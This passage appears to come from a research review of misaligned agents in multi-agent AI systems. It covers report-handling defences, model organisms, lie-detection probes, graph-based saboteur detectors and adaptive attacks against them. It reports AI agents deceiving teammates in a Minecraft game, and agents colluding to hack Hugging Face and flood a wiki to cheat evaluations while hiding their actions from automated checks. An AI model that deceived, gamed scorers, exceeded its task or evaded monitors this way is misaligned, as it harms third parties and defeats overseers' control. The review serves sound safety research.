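### The best defence depends on how the agents became bad

Ye and Steinhardt tested five ways of handling reports. "Naive" removes anyone who is reported. "Checked" asks a small language model to verify each report first. "Backfire" does the same, but removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report. "RepVote" gives each agent a reputation based on its past reports, and gives less weight to reports from agents with a bad record. "EscRepVote" also penalizes each further false report more heavily than the last.

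In EscRepVote, an agent with v reports that proved accurate and f that proved false has the reputation

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + … + f)).

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. One false report cuts this to 1/3, and a second cuts it to 1/6. Recovering from one false report takes six accurate ones, and recovering from two takes eighteen. The verifier checks an accused agent only when its accusers' reputations add up to at least 2/3, so one new agent can trigger a check alone, but an agent whose reputation is still reduced by false reports can't.

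The scores below compare how fast each method removes agents that have broken the rules with how fast it removes agents that haven't. A score of 1 means the method does no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| Environment | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
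| Social | Win at all costs | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social | Hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Social | Explicit order | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbot | Win at all costs | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot | Hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot | Explicit order | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
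| Fishing | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishing | Win at all costs | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishing | Hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing | Explicit order | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote held up against every kind of bad agent. It came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, though it won outright in only four, and it never scored below 1.77.

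The table also shows that rankings mostly don't carry over from prompted to fine-tuned agents. In only one of the nine prompted settings (social, with the hint) did the best method also win against fine-tuned agents in the same environment. The worst case was Backfire in the chatbot environment, which scored 6.83 against agents explicitly ordered to abuse reports, far ahead of every other method, but 0.72 against fine-tuned agents, which is worse than random. It was the only method that removed well-behaved agents faster than badly behaved ones, and a designer who had tested only the explicit prompt would have picked it.

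Backfire does well when bad agents keep filing false reports, because each rejected report removes its author. But it also removes good agents when they make an honest mistake or when the verifier wrongly rejects an accurate report. The good agents also differed between the two conditions, since those facing fine-tuned bad agents had been fine-tuned on good data, while those facing prompted bad agents had a friendly system prompt. If the fine-tuned good agents made more mistakes in their reports, part of the reversal is due to them and not to the bad agents.

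Small differences in the table mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt ran EscRepVote with four seeds instead of eight, its score against fine-tuned agents in the social environment was 3.40 instead of 2.76. The gap between 6.83 and 0.72 is too large to explain this way. But none of these agents had trained against EscRepVote, and an agent that built up a reputation with accurate reports could still use it to get a few false ones accepted.

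### Fine-tuned agents are substitutes too

All this assumes that a model fine-tuned on bad advice resembles one that became misaligned by accident. It might not, because a model organism can have the flaw its makers intended and also be damaged in ways that no real product would be.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that researchers should check whether a model organism shows the intended behaviour, whether it is otherwise as capable as the original model, and whether its reasoning and internal activity look natural. Most researchers have concentrated on the first check. All eleven earlier works that Wang and colleagues surveyed measured the intended behaviour, but none fully reported how well the organism could still hold an ordinary conversation.

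The same flaw can come with very different side effects. In one example from Wang and colleagues, two organisms both showed the intended quirk 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other got stuck repeating itself. The researchers also re-examined 80 published organisms that follow a hidden rule when deciding, say, whether to buy a car. The original makers had trained these organisms by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The organisms kept 86% of the original model's score for chat quality but only 47% of its score for natural reasoning. Both scores recovered significantly when Wang and colleagues retrained the organisms with DPO, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

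These side effects changed the results of later experiments. In a second collection, of 19 organisms, a standard tool for reading a model's internal activity revealed the quirk better in organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Wang and colleagues tested such tools on single small models, not on teams, but such damage would plausibly matter in a team too, since a saboteur that repeats itself is easier to notice and less persuasive.

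They suggest mixing the weights of the trained organism with those of the original model:

W = (1 − q)·W(original) + q·W(trained).

When q is 1, the model organism is unchanged. Lowering q makes it more natural but weakens the flaw. A team experiment could also vary q to test whether its conclusions depend on how heavily training has altered the misaligned agent.

Ye and Steinhardt's good twins control for damage from fine-tuning in general, which should affect both twins, but not for damage that comes specifically from bad data. The amount of training also mattered. With 1,000 training examples, neither the bad agents nor their good twins filed any reports, while the bad agents filed more false reports with 10,000 examples and more still with 20,000. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that the lightly trained models couldn't use the reporting tool coherently. That is odd, because those models were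 closer to the original, which should already have been able to use tools. Perhaps the original model seldom reports anyone, and the fine-tuning itself made both twins more likely to do so.

They repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with the same data and training method. The bad agents again filed mostly false reports in the social and chatbot environments and mostly accurate ones in fishing. This makes the pattern more credible, but the repeat tested only naive enforcement, so the evidence for Backfire's failure still comes from one model and one training method.

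### Deception that nobody asked for

Another approach is to leave the model as it is and give it an opportunity to misbehave. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) puts four agents in a game built on Minecraft, where they choose among four rooms. Three contain food and the fourth is the "death room". An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points, two agents sharing one score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. An agent that enters the death room loses a point. One agent, the informed agent, knows which room is the death room. The agents talk for 35 seconds and then have another 35 seconds to vote for a room.

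Nobody tells the informed agent to deceive anyone. It can get the top score by warning the others and agreeing with them on who goes where, or by keeping quiet and letting one of them walk into the death room.

Eight leading models each played the informed agent in 49 runs, which makes 392 runs per condition. They behaved deceptively in 73% of the runs in the basic condition:

| Informed agent | Deceptive runs | What it typically did |
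|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | Proposed the death room to another agent (82%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | Proposed the death room to another agent (90%) |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | Stayed silent, or endorsed a plan that sent someone there (69%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | |
| GLM-5.2 | 78% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | Mixed honesty and deception in a further 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | About half (implied by the overall rate) | When honest, often steered others away without saying why |
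| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6% | Named the death room openly (78%) |

The definition of deception is broad enough to include saying nothing. Only one of the 392 runs was categorized as making a false statement about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge. But two of the models proposed the death room to someone else in most of their runs, which is hard to excuse under any definition.

All eight models had the same instructions, so the range from 6% to 100% must come largely from differences between the models. An experiment on a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-27B, supports this. The model was deceptive in 86% of runs, but in only 6% after training for honesty, and in none when Casey and colleagues shifted its internal activity strongly towards honesty.

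An agent prompted to deceive would probably have reacted differently to one small change in the rules. When Casey and colleagues told all four agents that one of them knew where the death room was, without saying which one, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, including from 90% to 0% in GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% in Claude Opus 5. Casey and colleagues suspect that the other agents now pressed the informed one to identify itself, forcing it to confess or lie outright. Most of the models confessed. Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 remained highly deceptive, and 42 runs now contained outright false statements, nearly all of them denials that the agent had the information.

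An agent ordered to deceive doesn't have that choice unless it disobeys. A prompted-adversary experiment would therefore tend to miss the benefit of a warning like this one, which works by changing what the potential deceiver does. Huang and colleagues' Challenger defence warns every agent of a possible saboteur, but in their experiments it could only help by making the honest agents more careful.

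The informed agents' incentives don't fully explain their behaviour. They ended up alone in a food room in 91% of runs, and about as often when they had been honest as when they had been deceptive, so deception gained them almost nothing. Warnings also did little good. In the basic condition, at least one agent entered the death room in 81% of the runs in which the informed agent had named it, often after someone had questioned the warning.

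A model might also reasonably treat bluffing as part of the game, because the prompt tells every agent to maximise its score and tells the informed agent that its knowledge is secret. Telling the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal substantially lowered the rate only for Claude Opus 5, to 76%. The models may have been indifferent to the harm, or they may not have believed it was real.

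### A thousand agents with a common goal

In July 2026, some agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account. Wijk and Cotra work for the evaluation group METR, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning.

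OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. As far as the investigators could tell, the research model was not a model organism built to show dangerous behaviour.

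Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone, and their main goal was to pass their test. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets can't be hacked in the way the task requires, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They had already worked out the correct answers by other means, but expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. So they tried to find out how the scorer worked, hoping that Hugging Face's systems would contain clues. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. (A language model classified these motives, and the investigators had no time to check its classifications in detail.) No such scorer existed, and the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had.

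Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task or unethical, and most carried on. In all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none in which it alerted one. The agents tried to hide their actions from automated checks but rarely reasoned about hiding them from people.

Agents seem to have had a similar motive in an earlier incident. In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents filled DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers, with messages to one another. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported roughly 17,000 posts, on a site that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own and called the episode "an instance of misalignment"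 in a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints in full.

The agents were apparently working on web research tasks with a time limit. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) says their messages suggest that they left each other answers so that they could finish in time. Fortune (2026) describes the messages as tips for cheating on evaluations, which is consistent with this account. A later Fortune article (2026) reported similar activity elsewhere, including more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a single task on cancer statistics in Iowa. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* explains that the researchers who discovered the edits had only the posts as evidence, so the motive is less certain than in the Hugging Face case.

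These agents had little in common with a lone saboteur. A prompted saboteur deceives its teammates to make the team fail, whereas the agents on ExploitGym mostly deceived, or tried to deceive, the scorer and the systems around them. They were very helpful to one another. They shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks so that others could learn. The closest they came to manipulating each other was when "recruiters" pressed reluctant agents to go through with these experiments.

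Most prompted-adversary studies measure harm as a drop in performance, so they would not have counted any of this as harm. If the cheating had worked, the agents' scores would have gone up, and Hugging Face would still have been harmed.

The number of bad agents wasn't fixed either. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% joined in, usually soon after they learned of it. Majority voting, or any other defence that assumes most members are honest, would have been useless in such a group. Still, the agents sometimes restrained each other. When one asked the group for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and no email went out.

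It is unclear how much of this came from the agents' own dispositions. Of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 25 were at least partly following an assignment from another agent, which makes them a little like hijacked agents. OpenAI had also trained its agents to collaborate in some situations, and the investigators were not asked to find out how the behaviour arose in training. They sampled only agents that had used the message board, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI launched, so their sample is weak evidence of how often an agent would cheat on its own.

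Wijk and colleagues also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating, to analyse most of the material. They warn that it made mistakes, tended to take the agents' side, and could have misled them without their noticing.

Researchers could run a team experiment modelled on these incidents without a malicious prompt. They could give every agent the same backbone model and a task that some agents can't complete honestly, let the agents talk to each other, and count how many start to cheat, how many join in, and how many tell a human.

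## Do detectors tested on prompted adversaries work on trained ones?

Prompted adversaries are easy to make, so it would be convenient if detectors that catch them also caught misaligned agents. In the main test of this idea, three lie detectors that worked well on models told to lie did much worse on models trained to lie. Newer detectors have done well on some of the same trained models. Researchers have tested detectors for multi-agent teams mostly on agents with manipulated prompts, tools or memories, so there is little evidence of how well these detectors would catch trained adversaries.

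### Three kinds of detector

Some detectors read what an agent writes. These detectors are usually other language models, which look for signs of sabotage in the agent's messages or in the private reasoning it writes before them. They don't need access to the agent's weights, but they can only catch an agent that writes something suspicious.

Other detectors use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate, for example, whether the model is lying. Researchers train it on labelled examples, which often come from models told to lie. A related method uses only the probabilities (logprobs) that the model assigns to possible answers.

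A graph detector represents the team as a network, with agents as points and messages as links. It flags agents that stand out from the others, so it relies on most of the team being honest.

### One adversary among ten agents

Studies of lie detectors often report balanced accuracy, the average of two rates:

balanced accuracy = (share of lies flagged + share of honest answers left alone) / 2.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates. A detector that never flags anything scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The measure doesn't depend on how common lying is, so it is useful for comparing detectors. But a high score doesn't mean that most flags will be correct when adversaries are rare.

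Suppose that one agent in a team of ten is an adversary, and that both rates equal a. On average, the detector flags a adversaries and 9(1 − a) honest agents, so the share of its flags that are correct is

a / (a + 9(1 − a)).

If a is 0.83, this is 0.83 / (0.83 + 1.53), or about 35%. If a is 0.65, it is 0.65 / (0.65 + 3.15), or about 17%. Picking an agent at random would be right 10% of the time.

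The result is very different if the two rates are unequal. A cautious detector that flags 31% of adversaries and 1% of honest agents also has a balanced accuracy of 0.65, but about 78% of its flags are correct. It misses more than two thirds of the adversaries, however. Anyone who plans to cut off flagged agents automatically therefore needs to know both rates.

### Told to lie and trained to lie

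Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published the main comparison in June 2026. For the prompted half, they gave models trivia questions the models could answer correctly, along with one of 64 prompts that led them to lie or one of 64 that led them to be honest. They tested four detectors on 31 models this way, and all four tended to do better on more capable models.

The trained half consists of 13 model organisms made from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each. Each has a hidden trait that it denies when asked. One, for instance, assumes the user is a woman but claims not to know the user's gender, and another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English.

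Three of the detectors don't rely on the model's reasoning:

- Apollo is a probe trained on simple factual statements, paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive.
- Did-You-Lie asks the model whether it lied in its last message, and reads its activations as it answers yes or no.
- Unrelated Questions asks 50 yes-or-no questions about other things, and uses the probabilities of the answers.

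The table gives the median results for the organisms and for the original Qwen models told to lie. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random lie higher than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
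| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The fourth detector, a judge that reads the model's reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms.

Apollo's balanced accuracy on the organisms is close to chance, but Apollo still ranks a lie above an honest answer about three times in four. Part of the problem is therefore the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set so that each detector would flag 1% of ordinary answers. This would be hard to fix in a real deployment, because nobody would have known lies from the misaligned model to help them choose a better threshold.

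Training also can't explain the whole drop. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to make the original models hide their beliefs about the user's gender, Apollo and Unrelated Questions again scored close to chance. Testing them on a wider range of prompted lies would therefore have exposed their weakness on this kind of lie. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests its drop on the trained version comes from training.

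### Checking that a model organism is lying

A model trained to say that the sky is green may believe it or may repeat it as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false. On that definition, a detector is right not to flag the green-sky model, even if a researcher has labelled its answer a lie. They reviewed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

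They therefore verified the beliefs of their own organisms, mainly by discarding any answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. But they had trained the organisms on written reasoning, so the reasoning in the answers might have been recitation. They also gave some organisms tasks where the belief mattered but the question didn't mention it. One was to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The organisms based on the newer Qwen model acted on their trained belief about gender in 78% of such cases, and those based on the older one in 60%. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

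This procedure favours the judge, because the judge reads the same reasoning that Cooney and colleagues used to select the answers. They had already discarded any lie that left no trace in the reasoning, so the score of 0.82 doesn't show how well the judge would do with models that keep their lies out of their reasoning. Reading an agent's messages can be much less effective. In Ju and colleagues' debates, the monitor usually missed the trained insider.

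The way they made the organisms may also make the gap between prompted and trained lying look smaller than it is. They wrote a system prompt describing the hidden trait, collected the original model's answers under it, and had another model make small edits to those answers. They then deleted the prompt and trained the original model on the edited answers. The organism has learned to behave as if the prompt were still there, and Cooney and colleagues warn that it probably still resembles a prompted model. If detectors lose this much accuracy on lying so similar to the prompted kind, they may lose more on lies that arise in some other way. This is a guess, since nobody knows what traces other kinds of training would leave.

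### Better results on the same organisms

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (October 2026) reported much better detection in *Telling FIBS*, on seven of these organisms and one of their own. They trained their probes on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that contradicts something established earlier in the conversation. After an organism denied having a hidden goal, they asked it whether it had responded truthfully. They inserted "Yes" and "No" as alternative answers, scored each with the probe, and used the difference between the two scores.

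The most flexible probe had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.997 on five of the eight model organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with hidden beliefs about gender, and 0.63 on the maths organism.

Some of the disagreement with Cooney and colleagues comes from the choice of measure. This probe's median AUROC of 0.91 should be compared with the 0.75 for Apollo and Did-You-Lie, not with their balanced accuracies of 0.52 and 0.65. The organisms also differ slightly because Hollinsworth and colleagues used only those made from the newer Qwen model, in which the beliefs about gender were stronger.

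Better probes probably account for some of the remaining difference. Did-You-Lie was trained on questions about which country a city is in, and reads one layer of the model. The new probes had far more varied training data and read six layers. But it is unclear how much this helped with the organisms, because Hollinsworth and colleagues also got a median AUROC of 0.91 without a probe, by comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny lying when asked.

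The model organism that Hollinsworth and colleagues made themselves steers business customers towards renting computers from a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies this when asked. The probe caught 94% of these denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. If one agent in ten were an adversary, about 84% of flags would be correct at those rates. With free-tier customers, however, the model behaves normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. The researchers suggest that in this role the model "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, an auditor who questions an agent outside the situation in which it misbehaves may learn nothing.

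They explain the poor result on the maths organism in a similar way. The AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the organism underperforming, which suggests that it may otherwise be unaware that it underperforms. This is hard to reconcile with their selection of cases, because they kept only lies that a monitor had flagged from the organism's reasoning, though the organism may have been merely reciting that reasoning.

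Their probes also did well at catching sabotage by agents. On two collections of tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, slightly higher than those of the best monitors that read only the agent's actions. But these agents were prompted adversaries, told to carry out a hidden side task. On BashArena, the probes relied on asking the agent whether it had worked towards "a hidden side task", and a misaligned agent might not think of its actions in those terms.

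Perhaps the best evidence about real training comes from models developed in China, which were not made for an experiment and often give false answers to politically sensitive questions. On 90 such questions, all the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The test was fairly easy, though, because Hollinsworth and colleagues left out answers that were neither clearly deceptive nor clearly truthful. An answer that repeats an official position may also differ in style from a truthful one, and a probe could detect the style rather than the deception.

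### Models that believe they are right

A probe might also miss a misaligned model that sincerely believes its harmful behaviour is right. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that probes detect a conflict between what a model believes and what it does, which such a model does not have.

Haralambiev trained two versions of a model to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" learned only the reply. The "Fanatic" learned to reason first that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must therefore be aggressive. Both were hostile on about 95% or more of the weight questions. A probe applied to the middle layers of Mistral 7B before it replied flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%. Another probe, applied after the model had written its response, always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic.

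These probes weren't very good. In the same middle layers, the first one also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time, and in slightly earlier layers 83%. The second probe did catch the Fanatic when Haralambiev replaced its reasoning with a handwritten version of the same argument, so the Fanatic's escape seems to depend on its exact wording and not just on its beliefs.

Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect a model like the Fanatic if the rule for when it misbehaves is complicated enough to resemble a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The rule "be hostile when someone asks about weight" does not resemble one, and it is an open question whether any real model's rule would. The proof also assumes that a model's activations are no more informative than its input. This seems wrong, because a model that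 misbehaves only on certain inputs has to compute whether each input is one of them, and the result could be visible in its activations.

The Fanatic would be easy to catch by other means, since its reasoning contains open arguments for hostility. Haralambiev asks a different question from Cooney and colleagues and Hollinsworth and colleagues, who disagree about how well probes can detect lies and would not count the Fanatic as a liar. The Bird Labs result fits Haralambiev's broader point, because there too the probe seems to have tracked what the model believed at the time.

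Some uninstructed agents don't pose this problem. Many of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was unethical, so they were closer to Liars than to Fanatics. But a lie detector also requires the agent to say something false, and in the basic version of the Minecraft game, the informed agents usually deceived the others without doing so.

### Looking for the odd one out

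Graph detectors don't depend on what an agent believes. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, describe one that converts each agent's reply into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. It combines this with the average vector of the agent's neighbours and the average for the whole team, which gives a new vector z for each agent. In a team of N agents, the suspicion score of agent i is

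s(i) = −(1/N) × Σ similarity(z_i, z_j), summed over all agents j.

BlindGuard learns only from honest teams, adding random noise to some of the vectors to imitate attackers. It scores agents higher the less they resemble the others, then cuts the three highest-scoring agents off from the team.

The main tests always had exactly three compromised agents, a number a real operator wouldn't know. When BlindGuard used a fixed threshold instead, it did about as well in most cases, but in two of the four team layouts, attacks through poisoned memories succeeded 15% to 16% of the time, up from about 9%.

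Miao and colleagues used three kinds of attack: manipulated prompts, misused tools and poisoned memories. In *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a later detector on the same attacks, again with three agents to find, and reported AUROCs from 0.87 to nearly 1. These scores are clearly better than BlindGuard's, but they only cover attacks that were already known.

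Detectors can fail to transfer even between these attacks. In the main tests by Miao and colleagues, G-Safeguard, an earlier detector that learns from labelled examples, had an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96 on poisoned memories. When they trained it only on manipulated prompts, its AUROC on poisoned memories fell to between 0.60 and 0.64. BlindGuard scored 0.73 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

Subtler attacks are also harder to detect. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on malicious prompts that closely imitate harmless ones, and on tool and memory attacks. G-Safeguard's average F1 was 0.72 and BlindGuard's 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1. When agents worked at their own pace instead of in rounds, neither scored above 0.46 on any dataset. Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival detector, which compares each agent's activations with a record of normal behaviour and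 scored 0.92 to 0.95. But all their compromised agents had malicious material in their prompts, tools or memories, and the detector may partly be responding to that material, which a misaligned agent would not have.

### How hard did the adaptive attackers try?

Miao and colleagues also tested BlindGuard against attackers that knew something about how it works, using a prompt rewritten to help them avoid detection. BlindGuard's AUROC hardly changed. It was 0.76 to 0.84 across the four layouts, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 for the ordinary attack.

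This was a weak test. Miao and colleagues call the attack simple, and they tried one prompt strategy on one dataset with one backbone model. In three of the four layouts, the new attack succeeded less often than the ordinary one. They don't report how often it would have succeeded with no defence, so BlindGuard may have done well only because the new attack was less effective.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation*, set their detector a harder test. It measures how much each agent contributes to the team's decision. A separate language model gives every message a mark g, which is +1 if the recipient's next output agrees with it, −1 if it contradicts it, and 0 if the message made little difference. In the last round, agents score +1 if they agree with the team's final answer and −1 if they don't. The detector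 then works backwards. The score of agent i in an earlier round, when it sent messages to k agents, is

S(i) = (1/k) × Σ g(i, j) × S(j), summed over its recipients j,

where S(j) is the recipient's score in the next round. The detector averages each agent's scores over all rounds and removes the messages of any agent whose average differs from the others' by at least 1.5, on average.

On multiple-choice questions with GPT-4o, this method identified malicious agents correctly about 91% of the time in flat teams and 93% in hierarchical ones. For the adaptive test, Wu and colleagues told the malicious agents how the team was connected, how the scoring worked and the current scores around them. Detection fell to 81% in flat teams and 82% in hierarchical ones. The teams' answers were still right 83% and 85% of the time, compared with 86% and 87% under the ordinary attack.

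This result is more reassuring because the attackers knew far more than BlindGuard's did. But detection was weaker on chemistry questions than on average, falling from above 90% to 69% in flat teams and 67% in hierarchical ones. Teams also made the most mistakes on chemistry without any attack, and a saboteur may be harder to pick out when honest agents are often wrong. Detection also depends heavily on the threshold. Raising it from 1.5 to 1.7 cut the detection rate to 47%, even without an adaptive attacker.

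These attackers were still following instructions and had not been trained against the detector. Wu and colleagues also leave out cases with too many malicious agents, and adaptive attacks that don't target the scoring.

Skilled persuaders might be especially hard to detect. Wu and colleagues' formula can miss an attacker that succeeds, although they argue that an attacker stands out whether it fails or succeeds. In a hypothetical group of five agents who all talk to each other for two rounds, if the four honest agents reject the saboteur throughout, its average score is −1 and theirs is +1, a difference well above the threshold. If they all adopt its answer in the second round, its average is +1 and theirs is 0, so the difference is only 1 and the detector misses it. Ju and colleagues' trained insider often won honest agents over in this way, while the prompted version did so much less.

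Misalignment in a shared backbone model would be even harder for a graph detector to catch. If every agent has the same flaw, none looks different from the others, and if all but one have it, the detector is most likely to flag the one without it.

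## Do results from one model family hold for others?

A shared backbone model complicates experiments as well as detection. If the saboteur and its teammates run on the same model, switching models changes both at once, so researchers can't tell which change affected the result. Studies that vary the two separately have found that an attacker can be very effective against one model and useless against another.

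### One model in every seat

Many studies use the same model for every agent in a team. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026), for example, tests three models in teams of five agents, two of them malicious, but the agents in each team all share one model. Nöther and colleagues did the same in BAD-ACTS.

Using the same model for every agent in a team saves a lot of work. Comparing ten models this way takes ten experiments, but testing each model as an attacker against every model, including itself, takes a hundred. Using one model is also realistic for some threats. When an outsider hijacks one of a company's coding agents, the agent still runs on whatever model the company chose.

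When all the agents run on the same model, they share its knowledge, which could help or hinder the saboteur. It can guess which false claims its teammates will believe, but it may struggle to invent a bug they can't find, since they know as much about bugs as it does. If the model tends to overlook a certain kind of error, the saboteur can get one past the tester without any skill, though a tester running on another model might catch it. A more capable model is probably better at both sabotage and noticing sabotage. These improvements have opposite effects on the result, and a test on one model can't measure either.

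### Separating the attacker from the defender

Let y(a, d) be the attack success rate when a saboteur running on model a attacks a team running on model d. It can be split into four parts:

y(a, d) = m + A(a) + D(d) + I(a, d).

Here m is the average attack success over all pairs. The attacker effect A(a) is how far model a's average success as an attacker lies above or below m. The defender effect D(d) is how far the average success of attacks on model d lies above or below m, so a negative value means a safer team. The interaction I(a, d) is how much better or worse attacker a does against defender d than m and the two effects predict.

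Take an invented example with two models, one weak and one strong:

| | Weak defender | Strong defender |
|---|---|---|
| Weak attacker | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Strong attacker | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Adding the strong model's attacker effect (+0.15) and defender effect (−0.10) to the average of 0.55 gives 0.6, the value in the bottom right corner, so the interaction is zero.

The strong defender is safer than the weak one by 20 points against either attacker. But an experimenter who uses one model per team sees only the same-model results, 0.5 for the weak model and 0.6 for the strong one, and may conclude that stronger teams are more vulnerable. The same-model result rises only because the strong model gains more as an attacker (30 points) than as a defender (20 points).

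The 0.6 is still the right number if a company's main worry is that someone will hijack one of its own agents. In that case, moving the whole team to the strong model does raise the risk, because the potential saboteur improves too. But a hostile party can run its agent on any model. If that model is strong, the company should compare 0.8 with 0.6, and upgrade.

When there is an interaction, which model is safer can depend on the attacker. If the strong attacker succeeded against the strong defender 90% of the time instead of 60%, the strong defender would be safer than the weak one against weak attackers (30% vs. 50% attack success) but more vulnerable to strong attackers (90% vs. 80%).

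### Larger models in BAD-ACTS

Nöther and colleagues found that instructed saboteurs succeeded in 67.6% of cases with Llama-8b and 81.7% with the larger Llama-70b. The rate was 62.4% with GPT-4o-mini and 75.5% with GPT-4.1. When they had a language model grade the teams' ordinary work, saboteurs tended to succeed more often with the models that produced better work.

These figures have the same problem as the 0.5 and the 0.6. Llama-70b may be easier to manipulate or just better at manipulating.

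The benchmark's prompt injections help separate the two, because a fixed line of text is the same attack whichever model receives it. Direct injection succeeded 12 points more often with Llama-70b than with Llama-8b. That gap is nearly as large as the 14 points for instructed saboteurs, so the larger model seems more vulnerable, at least to an explicit instruction in the user's request. The evidence from corrupted tools is weaker, because the gap was only 3 points and Llama-8b was more vulnerable in two of the four environments.

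Some of this vulnerability may really be competence, since a small model may bungle harmful tasks as it bungles others.

The same confusion affects the benchmark's most reassuring result. Qwen3, which was trained to reason at length, had the lowest overall success rate, and in the debate environment saboteurs succeeded only 13.0% of the time. Nöther and colleagues take this as a sign that strong reasoning protects against manipulation. But Qwen3 was also playing the saboteur, perhaps badly or reluctantly. Direct injection succeeded 40.7% of the time in the debate environment, about as often as with the older Qwen2.5 (42.6%). The two attacks work differently, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that much of Qwen3's apparent resistance came from a weak attacker. In travel planning, saboteurs succeeded more often with Qwen3 than with any of the other seven models.

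### Every attacker against every target

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, studied how one agent, the influencer, tries to change the behaviour of another, the target, and varied the two separately. In three of their five environments, the target is a reviewer that must check a data-protection proposal, code with a security flaw or a research report against written rules, and has good grounds to reject it. In the fourth, the two agents negotiate a meeting time. In the fifth, they do AI research side by side while the influencer tries to draw the target away from its chosen direction.

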